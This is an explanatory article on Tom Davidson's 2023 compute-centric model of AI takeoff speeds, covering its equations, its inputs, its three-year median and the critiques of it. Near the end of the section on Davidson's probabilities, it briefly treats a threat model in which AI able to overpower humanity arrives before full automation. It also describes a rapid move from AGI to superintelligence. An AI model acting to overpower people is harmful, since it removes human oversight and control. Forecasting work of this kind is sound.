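# Critiques of the 2023 Compute-Centric Model of AI Takeoff Speeds

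## What the 2023 takeoff model calculates

In artificial intelligence (AI) forecasting, takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from doing a modest share of people's intellectual work to doing all of it. Its length affects how well people can prepare for the dangers or disruption that advanced AI may bring. In a short takeoff, clear warnings come late, and safety researchers have little time to study systems that resemble dangerous ones before the dangerous ones exist. If takeoff lasts for decades, governments and firms can adjust as it happens.

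In June 2023 Tom Davidson, of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), published *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, which estimates how long AI takeoff would last. The estimate comes from a simulation called the Full Takeoff Model (FTM), whose median result is about three years. According to *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, Epoch's staff coded the model, ran the simulation experiments and built a website where visitors can enter their own inputs and see how the result changes. The FTM extends Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's earlier forecast of when somebody could afford enough computing power to train human-level AI. In the FTM, research spending and the labour of early AI systems speed up the progress that Cotra had projected as a steady trend.

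### Takeoff length and arrival date

Takeoff length is the time from the year when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to the year when it could readily automate 100% of them. The second year is the arrival date. Davidson calls takeoff length "takeoff speed," although a higher number means a slower takeoff.

In that definition, a cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could in principle do remotely, or that the human brain does. This covers nearly all office work and much of a plumber's work, such as inspecting a leak, working out the cause and deciding what to do next. Davidson weights each task by how much people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that using AI for the task would be profitable, and that organisations could adapt their software and workflows within a year if they prioritised it.

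AI can readily perform a task once a capable system exists. To automate the task, the world also needs enough computing power to run as many copies as it takes to replace everyone who does it now. If people write a billion emails a day, AI could automate email only when it could write more than a billion equally good ones a day. Davidson defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can readily *perform* about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, whether as one system or as many narrow ones working together. AGI could therefore exist some time before the arrival date if chips were short, but in most of the simulations there are enough chips, and the two dates nearly coincide.

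The definition concerns what AI could do, so it can be met before any firm has replaced a worker. Davidson separates the takeoff of capabilities, which the FTM forecasts, from the takeoff of AI's impact, which also depends on regulation, caution, and how fast firms reorganise. He trusts the model less to predict impact. He concedes that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. One lucky product, such as a good driving system, might get AI to 5%, and by 50% the world might already have changed beyond recognition. At 20%, AI could add roughly $10 trillion a year to the world economy, assuming that world output is about $100 trillion a year and about half of it goes to human labour.

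Other writers define takeoff differently, so comparisons with Davidson's model can mislead. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom measures from human-level AI to AI far beyond the human level, a period that begins at about the point where Davidson's ends. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

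Takeoff length and arrival date need to be kept separate because the same change to the model can push them in opposite directions. Suppose the difficulty of building AGI is fixed, and a critic persuades Davidson that 20% automation is much easier to reach than he thought. Takeoff then starts earlier and lasts longer. But AI that helps with research also appears earlier and helps for longer, so AGI arrives sooner. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson roughly estimates from experiments with the model that shortening takeoff by two years, with the difficulty of AGI held constant, delays full automation by three. Making AGI itself easier to train, by contrast, both brings the arrival date forward and shortens takeoff. An objection that greatly changes the arrival date may therefore leave takeoff length largely unchanged, or even increase it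 when the critic's aim was to make AGI look further off.

### Effective compute

The FTM turns on one quantity, the size of the largest AI training run. Training is the process that fits an AI system to its data, and engineers count its cost in FLOP, single arithmetic operations by a computer. Because researchers keep finding better algorithms, a FLOP spent in 2025 achieves more than a FLOP spent in 2020. Davidson allows for this by counting effective compute: physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, with 2020 algorithms as the unit. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, one FLOP counts as ten. The model then rests on an identity:

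effective compute in the largest training run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

Software here means the efficiency of the algorithms, and FLOP per dollar is the quality of the hardware. Effective compute is the product of spending, FLOP per dollar and software, so their continuous growth rates add. The full-length *Takeoff speeds report* gives an example in which spending grows at 30% a year, FLOP per dollar at 40%, and software at 40%. Effective compute then grows at 110% a year, and a millionfold increase takes about 13 years.

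Converting an increase of that kind into a takeoff length requires an estimate of how much effective compute each level of automation needs. Davidson assumes that AGI could have been trained with the ideas of 2020, given enough compute and a few years for experts to experiment with it. His best guess for the compute needed, which he calls the AGI training requirement, is 1e36 FLOP (a one followed by 36 zeros). He treats all later algorithmic progress as reducing this requirement. He started from the Bio Anchors median of 1e35 FLOP for a somewhat less demanding kind of AI and multiplied it by ten to account for the harder target. The largest training run he knew of in July 2022, for Google's language model PaLM, took about 3e24 FLOP.

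During takeoff, AI must cross the effective FLOP gap, which is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AGI than to train AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times, or four orders of magnitude (OOMs; one OOM is a factor of ten), and he finds anything from one to eight OOMs plausible. If training AGI takes 1e36 FLOP, then, training AI that reaches the 20% mark takes 1e32. He interpolates the levels in between, and borrows the roboticist Hans Moravec's picture of human abilities as a landscape with water rising over it. Land area represents economic value, height represents difficulty, and effective compute sets the water level. The gap is how far the water rises between covering a fifth of the land and covering the last peak.

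A first estimate of takeoff length is therefore the gap in OOMs divided by the number of OOMs that the largest training run gains each year. This is only a first estimate because that rate is not constant. The FTM mainly calculates how the rate changes as AI starts to do some of the research.

### One step of the simulation

The simulation moves forward in small time steps. At each step, the program multiplies the three factors to get the effective FLOP of the largest training run, finds the share of tasks that AI can now perform, and checks that there is enough compute to run the required number of AI systems. For example, when the largest training run has just reached 1e32 effective FLOP, AI can perform 20% of tasks in the economy at large.

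AI labour then joins human labour in software research, hardware research, and the production of ordinary goods and services. Davidson assumes that AI research is somewhat easier to automate than the average job, so in his illustration AI may already be able to do 40% of AI research tasks at this step. Human workers move to the remaining tasks. Under a formula discussed below, automating 20% of tasks multiplies economic output by between 1.25 and 2, and automating 40% of research tasks multiplies the research done in a year by between 1.7 and 4.6. The exact multiple depends on how many copies of the AI systems the world chooses to run. Human effort has also been growing independently of automation, and the two effects multiply. If rising investment doubles the input to hardware research and AI doubles it again, the input quadruples.

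The extra work raises all three factors in the identity. Software research yields better algorithms. Hardware research yields more FLOP per dollar after a delay, since manufacturers must sometimes upgrade or build factories before they can produce a better chip design. The larger economy raises the training budget, because Davidson ties spending on the largest run to world output. If growth in output goes from 3% to 7% a year, growth in training spending also rises by four percentage points. The program multiplies the three new values to get a training run somewhat larger than the last, calculates the somewhat higher share of tasks that corresponds to it, and begins the next step.

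Humans contribute to the loop throughout, and AI contributes to software progress long before it can do all of the research, so the FTM shows no single moment at which AI starts to improve itself. Progress keeps getting faster, at a rate that depends on two ideas Davidson took from growth economics. One describes how research effort turns into progress, and the other describes how plentiful AI work combines with scarce human work.

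### How research turns into progress

Economists have long noticed that progress in a field can hold steady while the number of researchers keeps rising. Semi-endogenous growth models represent this by assuming that research drives progress but each advance makes the next one harder to find. Davidson reduces the model to the rule of thumb that every time the total research ever done in a field doubles, the technology doubles *r* times. His best guess for *r*, the return to research, is 1.25 for software and about 5 for hardware.

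The rule implies a rising price for progress. If *r* is 1.25, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency costs about 1.7 times as much research as the doubling before it. With *r* at 5.2, his more exact figure for hardware, the price goes up by only about 14% each time. In the notation that economists use, the growth of a technology T in a given year is

change in T = constant × R^λ × T^φ

where R is the research effort of that year. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects present research. At φ = 1 a constant research effort would produce exponential growth forever, and anything lower means that ideas get harder to find. The returns follow from it, as *r* = 1/(1 − φ). Davidson's returns correspond to φ of 0.2 for software and about 0.8 for hardware.

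The other exponent, λ, is the parallelization penalty. People who work on the same problem at the same time partly duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results, which economists call stepping on toes. A lower λ means a heavier penalty, and λ = 1 means none. At λ = 0.7, the default in the FTM, twice as many researchers do about 1.6 times as much effective research in a year, and ten times as many do about five times as much. λ matters a good deal because AI research labour would come from an enormous number of copies working in parallel, and Davidson applies the same λ to them as to people.

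Davidson estimated the returns to hardware research from a decent historical record. From 2006 to 2022, FLOP per dollar on graphics processors, the chips that train most AI systems, grew 28% a year, while cumulative research spending on semiconductors grew 5.4% a year, a ratio of 5.2. The same calculation gives 6.7 for 1970 to 2018 and 4.3 for the decade to 2018, so he settled on a figure between the extremes. He also made the returns shrink towards zero as chips approach physical limits. The record for software is much poorer. His figure of 1.25 comes from an assumed doubling time of two and a half years for the efficiency of AGI training algorithms, which is longer than most doubling times measured in particular domains, and from what he calls a shaky estimate of how fast research spending has grown.

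In this rule, FLOP per dollar depends on the total of all past hardware research, which responds slowly to changes in spending. If growth in annual spending jumps to 17% after a long period at 5%, the cumulative total takes about eight years to reach even 10% annual growth. A sudden increase in research spending therefore raises FLOP per dollar rather little in the short run, so when the FTM produces a takeoff of a few years, much of the speed has to come from elsewhere.

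### How AI work and human work combine

Suppose that AI can write all the code for a research project but cannot yet choose which experiments to run. Running a million more coders will help somewhat, and then stop helping. Economists represent this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. It gives the output Y of an activity made up of many tasks:

Y = (a₁x₁^ρ + a₂x₂^ρ + … + aₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

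Each x is the amount of work done on one task, and each a is that task's weight, with the weights adding up to one. The substitution parameter ρ sets how well more work on some tasks can make up for less work on others. At ρ = 1 the formula is a weighted sum, so extra work on one task can fully make up for a lack of work on another. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, in which more work on any task raises output without limit. When ρ is negative, more work on some tasks can raise output only up to a ceiling, which is lower the more negative ρ is. As ρ approaches negative infinity, output depends only on the scarcest task.

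Davidson's best guess is ρ = −0.5. In an example with two equally weighted tasks, one unit of work on each gives an output of 1. Increasing the work on the first task to a hundred units raises output to about 3.3. With unlimited work on the first task, output reaches 4 and stays there until the second task gets more work. But the people who used to do the first task can now move to the second, which doubles the work on it and raises output from 4 to 8.

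The ranges in the walk through one step come from two cases. If AI takes over a share x of the tasks and only matches the former human output on them, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − x) because the displaced people move to the remaining tasks. If AI work on its tasks is unlimited, the factor is 1/(1 − x) raised to the power 1 − 1/ρ, which is the third power for ρ = −0.5. Automating half of all tasks therefore multiplies output by between 2 and 8, and automating three quarters multiplies it by between 4 and 64. The upper limit is low while most tasks still need people and rises steeply as the last of them are automated.

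This way of treating automation predates Davidson's model. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, Epoch AI's mathematical account, cites the growth model of Aghion, Jones and Jones as one of the model's sources. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones argue that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". They show that this constraint can prevent explosive growth even when AI automates the production of ideas. Davidson's model includes the same constraint, and he still gets a short takeoff. His critics and defenders hardly dispute that the constraint exists, but they disagree about how strong it is.

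The FTM contains three of these functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each takes in capital, human labour, effective compute, a level of automation and a general measure of productivity. The outputs determine how much capital, compute and automation are available at the next step. The size of the human workforce and the productivity measure follow paths that nothing in the simulation can change.

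Davidson assigns a fixed share of tasks to capital (machines and equipment), and neither people nor AI can do those tasks. So even after AI can do every cognitive task, output does not grow in proportion to the number of AI systems. His "wild guess" is that unlimited AGI with no additional capital would raise world output about sixfold (a note in the longer report has fourfold) and speed up hardware research about a hundredfold.

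Software research needs few buildings and little machinery, but it does need computers to run experiments. In the model, physical compute plays the role in software research that capital plays elsewhere. Researchers test a new algorithm by training systems with it, so a limited stock of chips limits how many trials they can run, whether the researchers are people or AI. Because this input is physical compute and not effective compute, it grows only with more or better chips, not with better algorithms.

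### Wake-up

When Davidson wrote, investment in AI hardware and software was tens of billions of dollars a year, but he believed that AI short of AGI could add tens of trillions to world output. He reasoned that investors and governments would eventually notice this gap and then spend about as fast as the industry could absorb the money. He calls the point when they notice "wake-up". In the FTM, it comes when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, which corresponds to about $3 trillion a year of added output.

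Several growth rates change at wake-up:

| Quantity | Before wake-up | After wake-up |
|---|---|---|
| Human labour in software research | about 20% a year | 25% a year |
| Human labour and capital in hardware research | about 4% a year | 17% a year |
| World spending on AI chips | slower, on existing trends | doubles about every three years |
| Share of the world's AI chips in the largest training run | slower, on existing trends | about triples each year, up to a cap |

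The factor in the last row does the most to make a very short takeoff possible. The largest training run in 2022 used so few of the world's chips that Davidson estimated a developer could have made it one thousand to ten thousand times larger without any more chips being made. He expected this room for expansion to shrink to a factor of ten to a hundred by 2030, as training budgets grew faster than chip production, and he put the practical maximum for a training run at about a tenth of the world's computing capacity. If much of the room remains when takeoff begins, and the effective FLOP gap is narrow, a developer could cross most of the gap by buying up chips. The speed of this expansion is less certain than it appears in the table, because Davidson gives it both as a tripling every year and as a continuous growth rate of 72 to 75%, which is closer to a doubling.

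The world also devotes more compute to running AI systems that do research. For software research, the share rises quickly to a cap of about 20% of all compute.

Wake-up at 6% comes well before takeoff starts at 20%, so all of takeoff happens under the faster growth rates. Davidson chose the rates by looking at precedents such as American defence research after the Second World War, the growth of the chip manufacturer TSMC, and wartime munitions output, and he describes the resulting assumptions as "hacky". He did not derive the rates or the threshold from investors' incentives. Having everybody change their behaviour at a single threshold is crude, though a forecast of this kind needs some account of how spending will respond to success.

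### The best guesses

The inputs that matter most for the later disputes are these:

| Input | Best guess | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
| AGI training requirement | 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms | How far off AGI is |
| Effective FLOP gap | 4 OOMs (10,000 times) | How much harder AGI is to train than AI that can readily perform 20% of tasks |
| Parallelization penalty, λ | 0.7 | How much extra simultaneous researchers add |
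| Substitution parameter, ρ | −0.5 | How tightly the tasks that AI cannot do hold back the rest |
| Software returns | 1.25 | Doublings of algorithmic efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research |
| Hardware returns | about 5 | Doublings of FLOP per dollar for each doubling of cumulative research |
| Wake-up | 6% of tasks | When investment speeds up |

Davidson gives each input a conservative value, which makes takeoff slower, and an aggressive value, which makes it faster. The median of about three years comes from 10,000 runs, not from a single run with the values in the table. Each run draws its inputs from the ranges around those values, with some correlation between the draws, so that a high training requirement tends to go with a wide gap. The program redraws any combination that would imply that AI can already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This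 excludes scenarios in which AGI is easy and the gap is very wide, which lowers the typical gap in the accepted runs from 4 OOMs to 3.3. The published medians vary a little between versions of the model. The report gives 2043 for full automation, after a takeoff of 2.9 years, and the website's description gives 2045 and 3.6 years.

Some of the model's best guesses were soon out of date. *Takeoff speeds update*, a later attempt to refit the model to newer data, replaced two of its main settings. Effective compute had been growing about twelvefold a year, compared with roughly 2.5-fold in the original model. Its author also judged that AI could already do useful work amounting to between 1 and 10% of the tasks in AI research, which lowered the AGI training requirement from 1e36 to about 1e32 FLOP. Davidson had originally given 1e32 FLOP as the requirement for AI that could perform only a fifth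 of cognitive tasks.

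## The case that takeoff would be short

Davidson reached his median of three years through a series of estimates that started at eight. He began with a calculation simple enough to do by hand, then added complications in stages, so readers can see how much each one lengthens or shortens takeoff.

### From eight years to three

For the hand calculation, he assumed that developers would demonstrate their AI systems but nobody would put them to work, so progress would depend on human investment alone. After wake-up, he expects world spending on AI chips to grow by about 22% a year, FLOP per dollar by about 23% at first, and software by 31%. Together these raise the effective compute of the largest training run by about a third of an OOM a year. He uses 0.4 to allow for the faster hardware progress he expects later. For the first few years, a developer can also give the largest run a growing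 share of the world's chips, which raises the rate to about 0.7 OOMs a year. If the gap is 4 OOMs, the growing share accounts for one of them and the other three take about eight years at the slower rate, so the average over the whole gap is 0.5 OOMs a year. If the gap is 2 OOMs, the growing share accounts for half of it, and takeoff would last two or three years.

Davidson then ran the FTM with human investment but still without automation. Takeoff lengthened to about 12 years, because the FTM includes delays and complications that the hand calculation ignores. For example, manufacturers need months or years to make enough of a new chip for it to be a significant share of the chips in use.

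Once he let AI do some of the research and produce some of the goods, takeoff fell to about five years. His summary table leaves out the 12-year figure and goes from eight years to five, which makes the effect of automation look modest. In a like-for-like comparison, automation cuts takeoff from 12 years to five, a factor of about 2.5.

AI's help with research is small at first. In his companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guesses that when AI reaches the 20% mark in the wider economy, it will speed up AI research by a factor of about 1.3 if it can do 20% of the research tasks, and about 1.8 if it can do 40%. Most of the acceleration comes near the end. In Davidson's simulations, the median doubling time for software is 2.4 years five years before full automation, 1.2 years two years before, and about ten weeks one year before. The doubling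 time of world output falls from 8.4 years to 0.7 years over the same period, though he considers this output growth too fast, because the FTM has no delay between building an AI system and putting it to use.

The final two-year reduction came when he replaced the single best guess for each input with the 10,000 random draws, a method called Monte Carlo analysis. The typical gap was narrower in those runs, which lowered the median from five years to about four. The other year came from the possibility that AI research is much easier to automate than other work, so that progress is already fast when takeoff starts. Part of this second reduction depends on which year is counted as the start. Measured from the year AI could readily automate 20% of the tasks in software and hardware research to the year it could automate all of them, the median takeoff is 4.3 years.

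Takeoff lasts less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth. The shortest takeoffs mostly combine a narrow gap with plenty of room to buy more chips. These figures exclude the runs in which AI could not automate everything by 2100, which make up at least a tenth of the total. Including them would probably shift the distribution toward somewhat slower takeoffs, since a high training requirement tends to go with a wide gap.

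### Why a slow takeoff is hard to construct

Davidson thinks that his main conclusions hold even for people who reject the compute-centric framework. The simplest version of his argument, in Davidson's longer summary, is that these three beliefs are hard to hold together:

- AI systems short of AGI will have a huge impact, worth tens or hundreds of trillions of dollars a year.
- AGI does not take an extremely large amount of compute to train.
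- Decades will pass between those systems and AGI.

If AI short of AGI is very valuable, investors will put far more money into it, and the systems themselves will do a good deal of AI research. Both will make the largest training run grow quickly. Unless AGI is extremely expensive to train, training runs will then be large enough to produce it within about ten years, so takeoff would not last decades.

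A sceptic who expects takeoff to last decades has to believe either that AGI is extremely hard to train or that money and AI labour would not turn into fast progress. Denying that AI short of AGI will have a huge impact doesn't help, because takeoff begins only when AI becomes able to have that impact, and a later start leaves less time before AGI. Davidson takes the second possibility seriously. He points out in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that new researchers may need years before they contribute anything at the frontier, that the supply chain for chips is immensely complex, and that the tasks AI still cannot do may hold back the rest. He gives a probability of about 40% to a takeoff of more than five years.

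Davidson is more confident that takeoff will last no more than ten years unless AGI is very hard to develop. Progress was already fast in 2023. OpenAI had estimated that algorithms for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, doubled in efficiency every 16 months, and Epoch AI's estimate was ten months. With rising investment and help from AI itself, Davidson expects effective compute in the largest training run to grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff, and perhaps a hundredfold. Ten years of fivefold growth is about 7 OOMs. If that much progress did not take AI from automating 20% of tasks to automating all of them, full automation would have to be far harder than 20% automation. Reaching 20% was itself well beyond the AI of 2023, whose revenues suggested that it could not yet readily automate even 1% of tasks. Davidson found it hard to produce a takeoff of more than ten years in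 the FTM without setting the AGI training requirement at 1e38 FLOP or more, a hundred times his best guess.

Davidson's other main conclusion is that, for a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff means AGI arrives earlier, because AI starts helping with research sooner. The same reasoning raised his probability of AGI by 2060. AGI will fail to arrive by then only if nobody develops, before about 2040, an AI good enough to bring AGI within the following two decades, and such an AI could be much less capable than AGI. Critics have disputed both conclusions, but both follow closely from how the FTM works.

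Davidson had earlier worried, as growth economists do, that AI able to do 90% of tasks would be held up by the remaining 10%. His model still includes that bottleneck, but he now thinks that AI at 90% would speed up research and attract investment so much that the last 10% would not take long. How quickly AI could learn to do those remaining tasks is probably the central point of disagreement between him and those who expect bottlenecks to keep takeoff slow.

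None of this requires a sudden leap in AI's abilities. In 2018 Paul Christiano argued that AI would probably improve continuously, and he expected a slow takeoff. Davidson agrees that progress will probably be continuous but points out that continuous progress can be very fast. Even without sudden jumps, he gives about a 15% chance to a takeoff of under a year and 60% to one of under five years.

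The research group AI Impacts found that programs took decades to cross the human range in chess, Go and draughts, so it would be surprising if AI crossed that range on most valuable work in under ten years. Davidson suggests several ways to reconcile this history with his forecast. The games attracted less investment, their programmers had no help from AI, and the range among people paid to play is much narrower than the range from beginner to champion. But he also allows that the gap may be wider than he assumed, and he considers the question unresolved.

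### From AGI to superintelligence

Davidson expects superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks, less than a year after AGI unless people deliberately slow down. He did not focus on this question in his research, and the estimate rests on a simpler argument than the three-year median does. Algorithmic efficiency was already doubling about once a year with human researchers alone, and AGI would multiply the labour available for software research more than tenfold.

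On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reproduces one of Davidson's worked examples. In the example, 20,000 good researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, which takes 40,000 researcher-years. By the time AGI exists, a doubling takes a hundred times as much work, or four million researcher-years. A developer trains AGI with 1e32 FLOP over four months, then uses a tenth of that computing power to run copies that each need 1e16 FLOP per second. That is enough for 100 million copies, which could do four million researcher-years of work in about two weeks, though Davidson puts the doubling at about a month.

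The example leaves out the parallelization penalty. Under the FTM's default of λ = 0.7, 100 million researchers do only about 390 times as much effective research as 20,000, and the first doubling takes about six months. But the example is also conservative about the number of copies. Davidson calculates that at his best-guess training requirement of 1e36 FLOP, developers could run about ten trillion, which would more than make up for the penalty.

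He thinks it more likely than not that software progress would then feed on itself, each doubling coming faster than the one before, until the total cognitive output of AI had risen by several orders of magnitude. By then, AI would also be designing better chips and raising the output of chip factories. He admits the estimate could fail if software improvements have become much harder to find, or if researchers have to wait for expensive experiments and for training runs that last months. It could also fail if AGI needs less than about 1e28 FLOP, because developers may then have too few copies to speed up research much. Even with such obstacles, he expects superintelligence within the year.

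### Davidson's own probabilities

Davidson adjusted the simulation's output by eye to reach his own forecast. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff of under a year, mostly because AI might improve in a sudden jump, which the FTM cannot represent. He gives about a 6% chance to a jump, somewhere around the human range, equal to more than ten years of progress at earlier rates. He then lengthened takeoff in general by about 30% to allow for ordinary delays, such as the time it takes to bring AI into research, move people to new work and gather training data.

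| Percentile | Takeoff length in the simulations (years) | Davidson's own estimate (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 10 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 20 |

His adjustments nearly cancel out at the median but widen the tails of the distribution. The two medians agree, but this isn't independent evidence for a three-year takeoff, because he started from the simulation and modified it. He changed the 90th-percentile figure by well over 30%, and he describes all his probabilities as "massively in flux".

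These changes respond to several limitations that Davidson lists himself. The FTM has no delay in deploying AI or in moving workers to new tasks, and it assumes that AI improves smoothly as developers add compute and research. It treats software and compute as the only inputs to AI, leaving out data and simulated training environments. Takeoff could be slower if those are hard to increase, or faster if they are easy to increase. The model also assumes that developers could reach AGI by improving present methods. Davidson's adjusted figures do not account for an unusually large effort to slow down out of caution.

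He also thinks takeoff length may overstate the time people would have to react. AI that gives a clear warning of danger probably comes some time after the 20% mark, and AI that could overpower humanity probably comes before the 100% mark. Firms take time to deploy new systems, so the public would see the warnings later still. He expects many fewer years than the FTM gives, and possibly none, between the day AI actually adds $10 trillion a year to the economy and the day it could overpower humanity.

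### Sympathetic readers

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, welcomed the draft when Davidson posted it on the forum LessWrong in January 2023. He called it the best existing model of takeoff for now, and predicted that later researchers would criticise it and build on it instead of starting from scratch. He had commented on drafts and written most of the post's description of the framework, but he did not share all of its best guesses. When he set the AGI training requirement to 3e29 FLOP, software returns to 2.5 and the effective FLOP gap to 2 orders of magnitude, AI in the model could do 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and progress ran away in mid-2028. This resembled a scenario he had written almost two years earlier. He also thought the higher software returns fitted the evidence better.

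In a later comment under *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo wrote that the FTM was "still (unfortunately) the world's best model of AGI takeoff". He also praised LessWrong there for rewarding such work, so he probably wrote the comment for the forum's review of posts from 2023, which opened at the end of 2024. According to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, published on 6 February 2025, 408 people voted and Davidson's post came twelfth. The vote measures how much forum members valued the post, and Kokotajlo was comparing the FTM with other models, so its three-year estimate could still be wrong.

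Alexander's June 2023 explanation of the model, based on the draft, brought it to a wider audience. He compared AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous at every point but dangerously steep to ski down. He had used the phrase "slow takeoff" for the sort of scenario Davidson describes, but now thought the term a misnomer.

Alexander also doubted the model's numbers. He suspected that forecasters with many uncertain inputs adjust them, perhaps without noticing, until the result agrees with what people around them already believe, and the model's arrival date of 2043 matched prevailing opinion rather well. He worried less about this bias in the estimate of takeoff length, because there was no prevailing opinion for Davidson to match and the answer sounded strange, though the inputs could still be wrong. He also thought the model's wake-up date of about 2034 already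 looked much too late, and that AI might already be able to do 20% of jobs.

Alexander then tried different inputs on the model's website. He could easily change the arrival date, but found it much harder to remove the sharp acceleration in software and hardware progress. Setting λ close to zero removed it, because the extra AI researchers then added almost nothing. An extreme setting for how well AI labour substitutes for human labour, at which bottlenecks dominate, also removed it. (Alexander describes this as a value of ρ near zero, but in the CES formula tight bottlenecks correspond to a strongly negative ρ.) He thought neither setting matched what economists observe in real economies, although a workforce of 100 million disembodied researchers would be unusual enough to behave differently. The website's "conservative" preset, which makes many inputs cautious at once, removed the acceleration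 too, even after he returned those two inputs to their best-guess values.

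## Objections about what the model leaves out

Kokotajlo and Alexander mostly argued about the settings of the FTM. Other readers accept its feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI, but think the model omits something that would change the result. Some expect scarce inputs or missing ideas to slow the loop, while others expect a new idea to let AI advance faster than the compute curve implies.

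Trent Kannegieter made the most detailed case for slower progress. He presented his criticisms to Davidson in 2023 and published them that December with Davidson's encouragement. He did not dispute the loop, and he meant his five arguments to be independent of one another. One, that extra researchers add less than the FTM assumes, belongs to an older dispute among economists. The other four concern data, abstract reasoning, economic growth and the supply of chips.

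He aimed these objections mainly at the arrival date. An obstacle that developers meet before AI can do 20% of tasks delays the start and end of takeoff together, so it need not change how long takeoff lasts. Takeoff gets longer only if an obstacle slows progress more after the 20% mark than before it.

### Data

The FTM multiplies software, FLOP per dollar and spending, and has no term for data. Kannegieter thinks this matters because language models owe much of their success to Internet text, which may be getting worse. AI-generated writing is cheap to produce, so later models will increasingly train on the output of earlier ones. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, in *The Curse of Recursion* (2023), found that models trained this way lose the rarer parts of the original data, an effect they call model collapse. Kannegieter compares it to photographing a photograph, with more of the original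 lost in each copy. Paying people for fresh data may not solve the problem. He cites an estimate that between 33% and 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, used language models to do the work.

He also expects people to withhold data. Authors and picture agencies had sued AI developers over copyright, and the *New York Times* had begun to remove its articles from training sets. Large companies can afford fines, but a court could ban models trained on unlawfully used work. One popular training set, BookCorpus, holds fewer than 8,000 distinct books and contains 788 copies of a notice asking readers who had not bought the book to buy it. Health care makes up 18% of the American economy, and he thinks the doctors' lobby is strong enough to keep useful records from developers.

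Davidson agreed with the direction of this argument, but thought that synthetic data, which AI systems generate for training, might end up better than random Internet text. Kannegieter answered that each synthetic example would have to be true to the real world, and that the examples together would have to occur in realistic proportions. In a separate debate about the FTM, an OpenAI employee was more optimistic. He pointed out that mathematicians have always produced their own training data by writing proofs and learning from each other's, and that a large population of AI systems could do the same. His opponent suspected that data would become scarce at the worst moment, around AGI, when AI has learned what it can from human work.

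Davidson had already acknowledged that the model omits data. In the summary that Open Philanthropy published, he suggested that a fuller model might replace the effective FLOP gap with a "FLOP-data gap", which developers could cross with more compute or better data. He also noted that, unlike the other inputs, the supply of high-quality data was not already doubling every one to three years, which is one reason to expect data to slow takeoff.

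The evidence for a general data shortage now looks weaker. Kannegieter cited Pablo Villalobos and colleagues, who estimated in *Will We Run Out of ML Data?* (2022) that developers might exhaust high-quality text by 2026. It is now 2026, and AI has kept improving. Villalobos and colleagues also called their own assumptions unrealistic because they left out major gains in data efficiency.

A general shortage of data would delay the 20% mark along with the 100% mark. Closed medical records are a bigger threat to the three-year estimate. Without them, AI could still do enough office work to reach the 20% mark, yet be unable to do much of what doctors do. Because takeoff ends only when AI can do everything, one large sector that withholds its data could delay the end of takeoff by itself.

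### Reasoning that more compute may not supply

Davidson assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020, but Kannegieter doubts this. He thinks language models learn which words tend to occur together, and do not form general principles that they can apply to unfamiliar situations, as human professionals constantly do. An investor has to make sense of a war or an earthquake unlike any on record, whereas a chess program always plays by the same rules.

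He collected several experiments in support:

- Lukas Berglund and colleagues, in *The Reversal Curse* (2023), trained models on statements such as "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany". When they asked who the ninth chancellor was, the models were no likelier to produce Scholz's name than a random one.
- Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), invented a programming language identical to Python except that it counts positions in a list from one instead of zero. Models that could predict the output of Python programs well did badly on the invented language.
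- Zhijing Jin and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023), found that models did no better than chance at telling the two apart. Kannegieter pointed out that they had not tested people for comparison.
- The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is a set of visual puzzles that François Chollet designed in 2019 so that a solver must infer a new rule from a few examples. Melanie Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V on Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, gave 31% as the best score any program had reached, against an average of 84% for people.

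Kannegieter concluded that AI would remain a tool under human supervision wherever a single error could be catastrophic. He did not expect start-ups to ignore the risk and automate such work, because fewer than 1% of American businesses provide more than half of the jobs, and these large firms have reputations and legal liabilities to protect. He thought researchers would eventually solve the problem, perhaps with one or two major breakthroughs, but the FTM does not account for the time this would take.

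Davidson replied that many of these weaknesses shrink as models grow. He argued that understanding cause and effect helps a model predict text it has never seen, so training should reward it. Kannegieter agreed that such understanding would be useful, but said this did not show that existing models had it. Davidson conceded that full automation might need new algorithms, for example for memory, and that finding them could cause significant delay.

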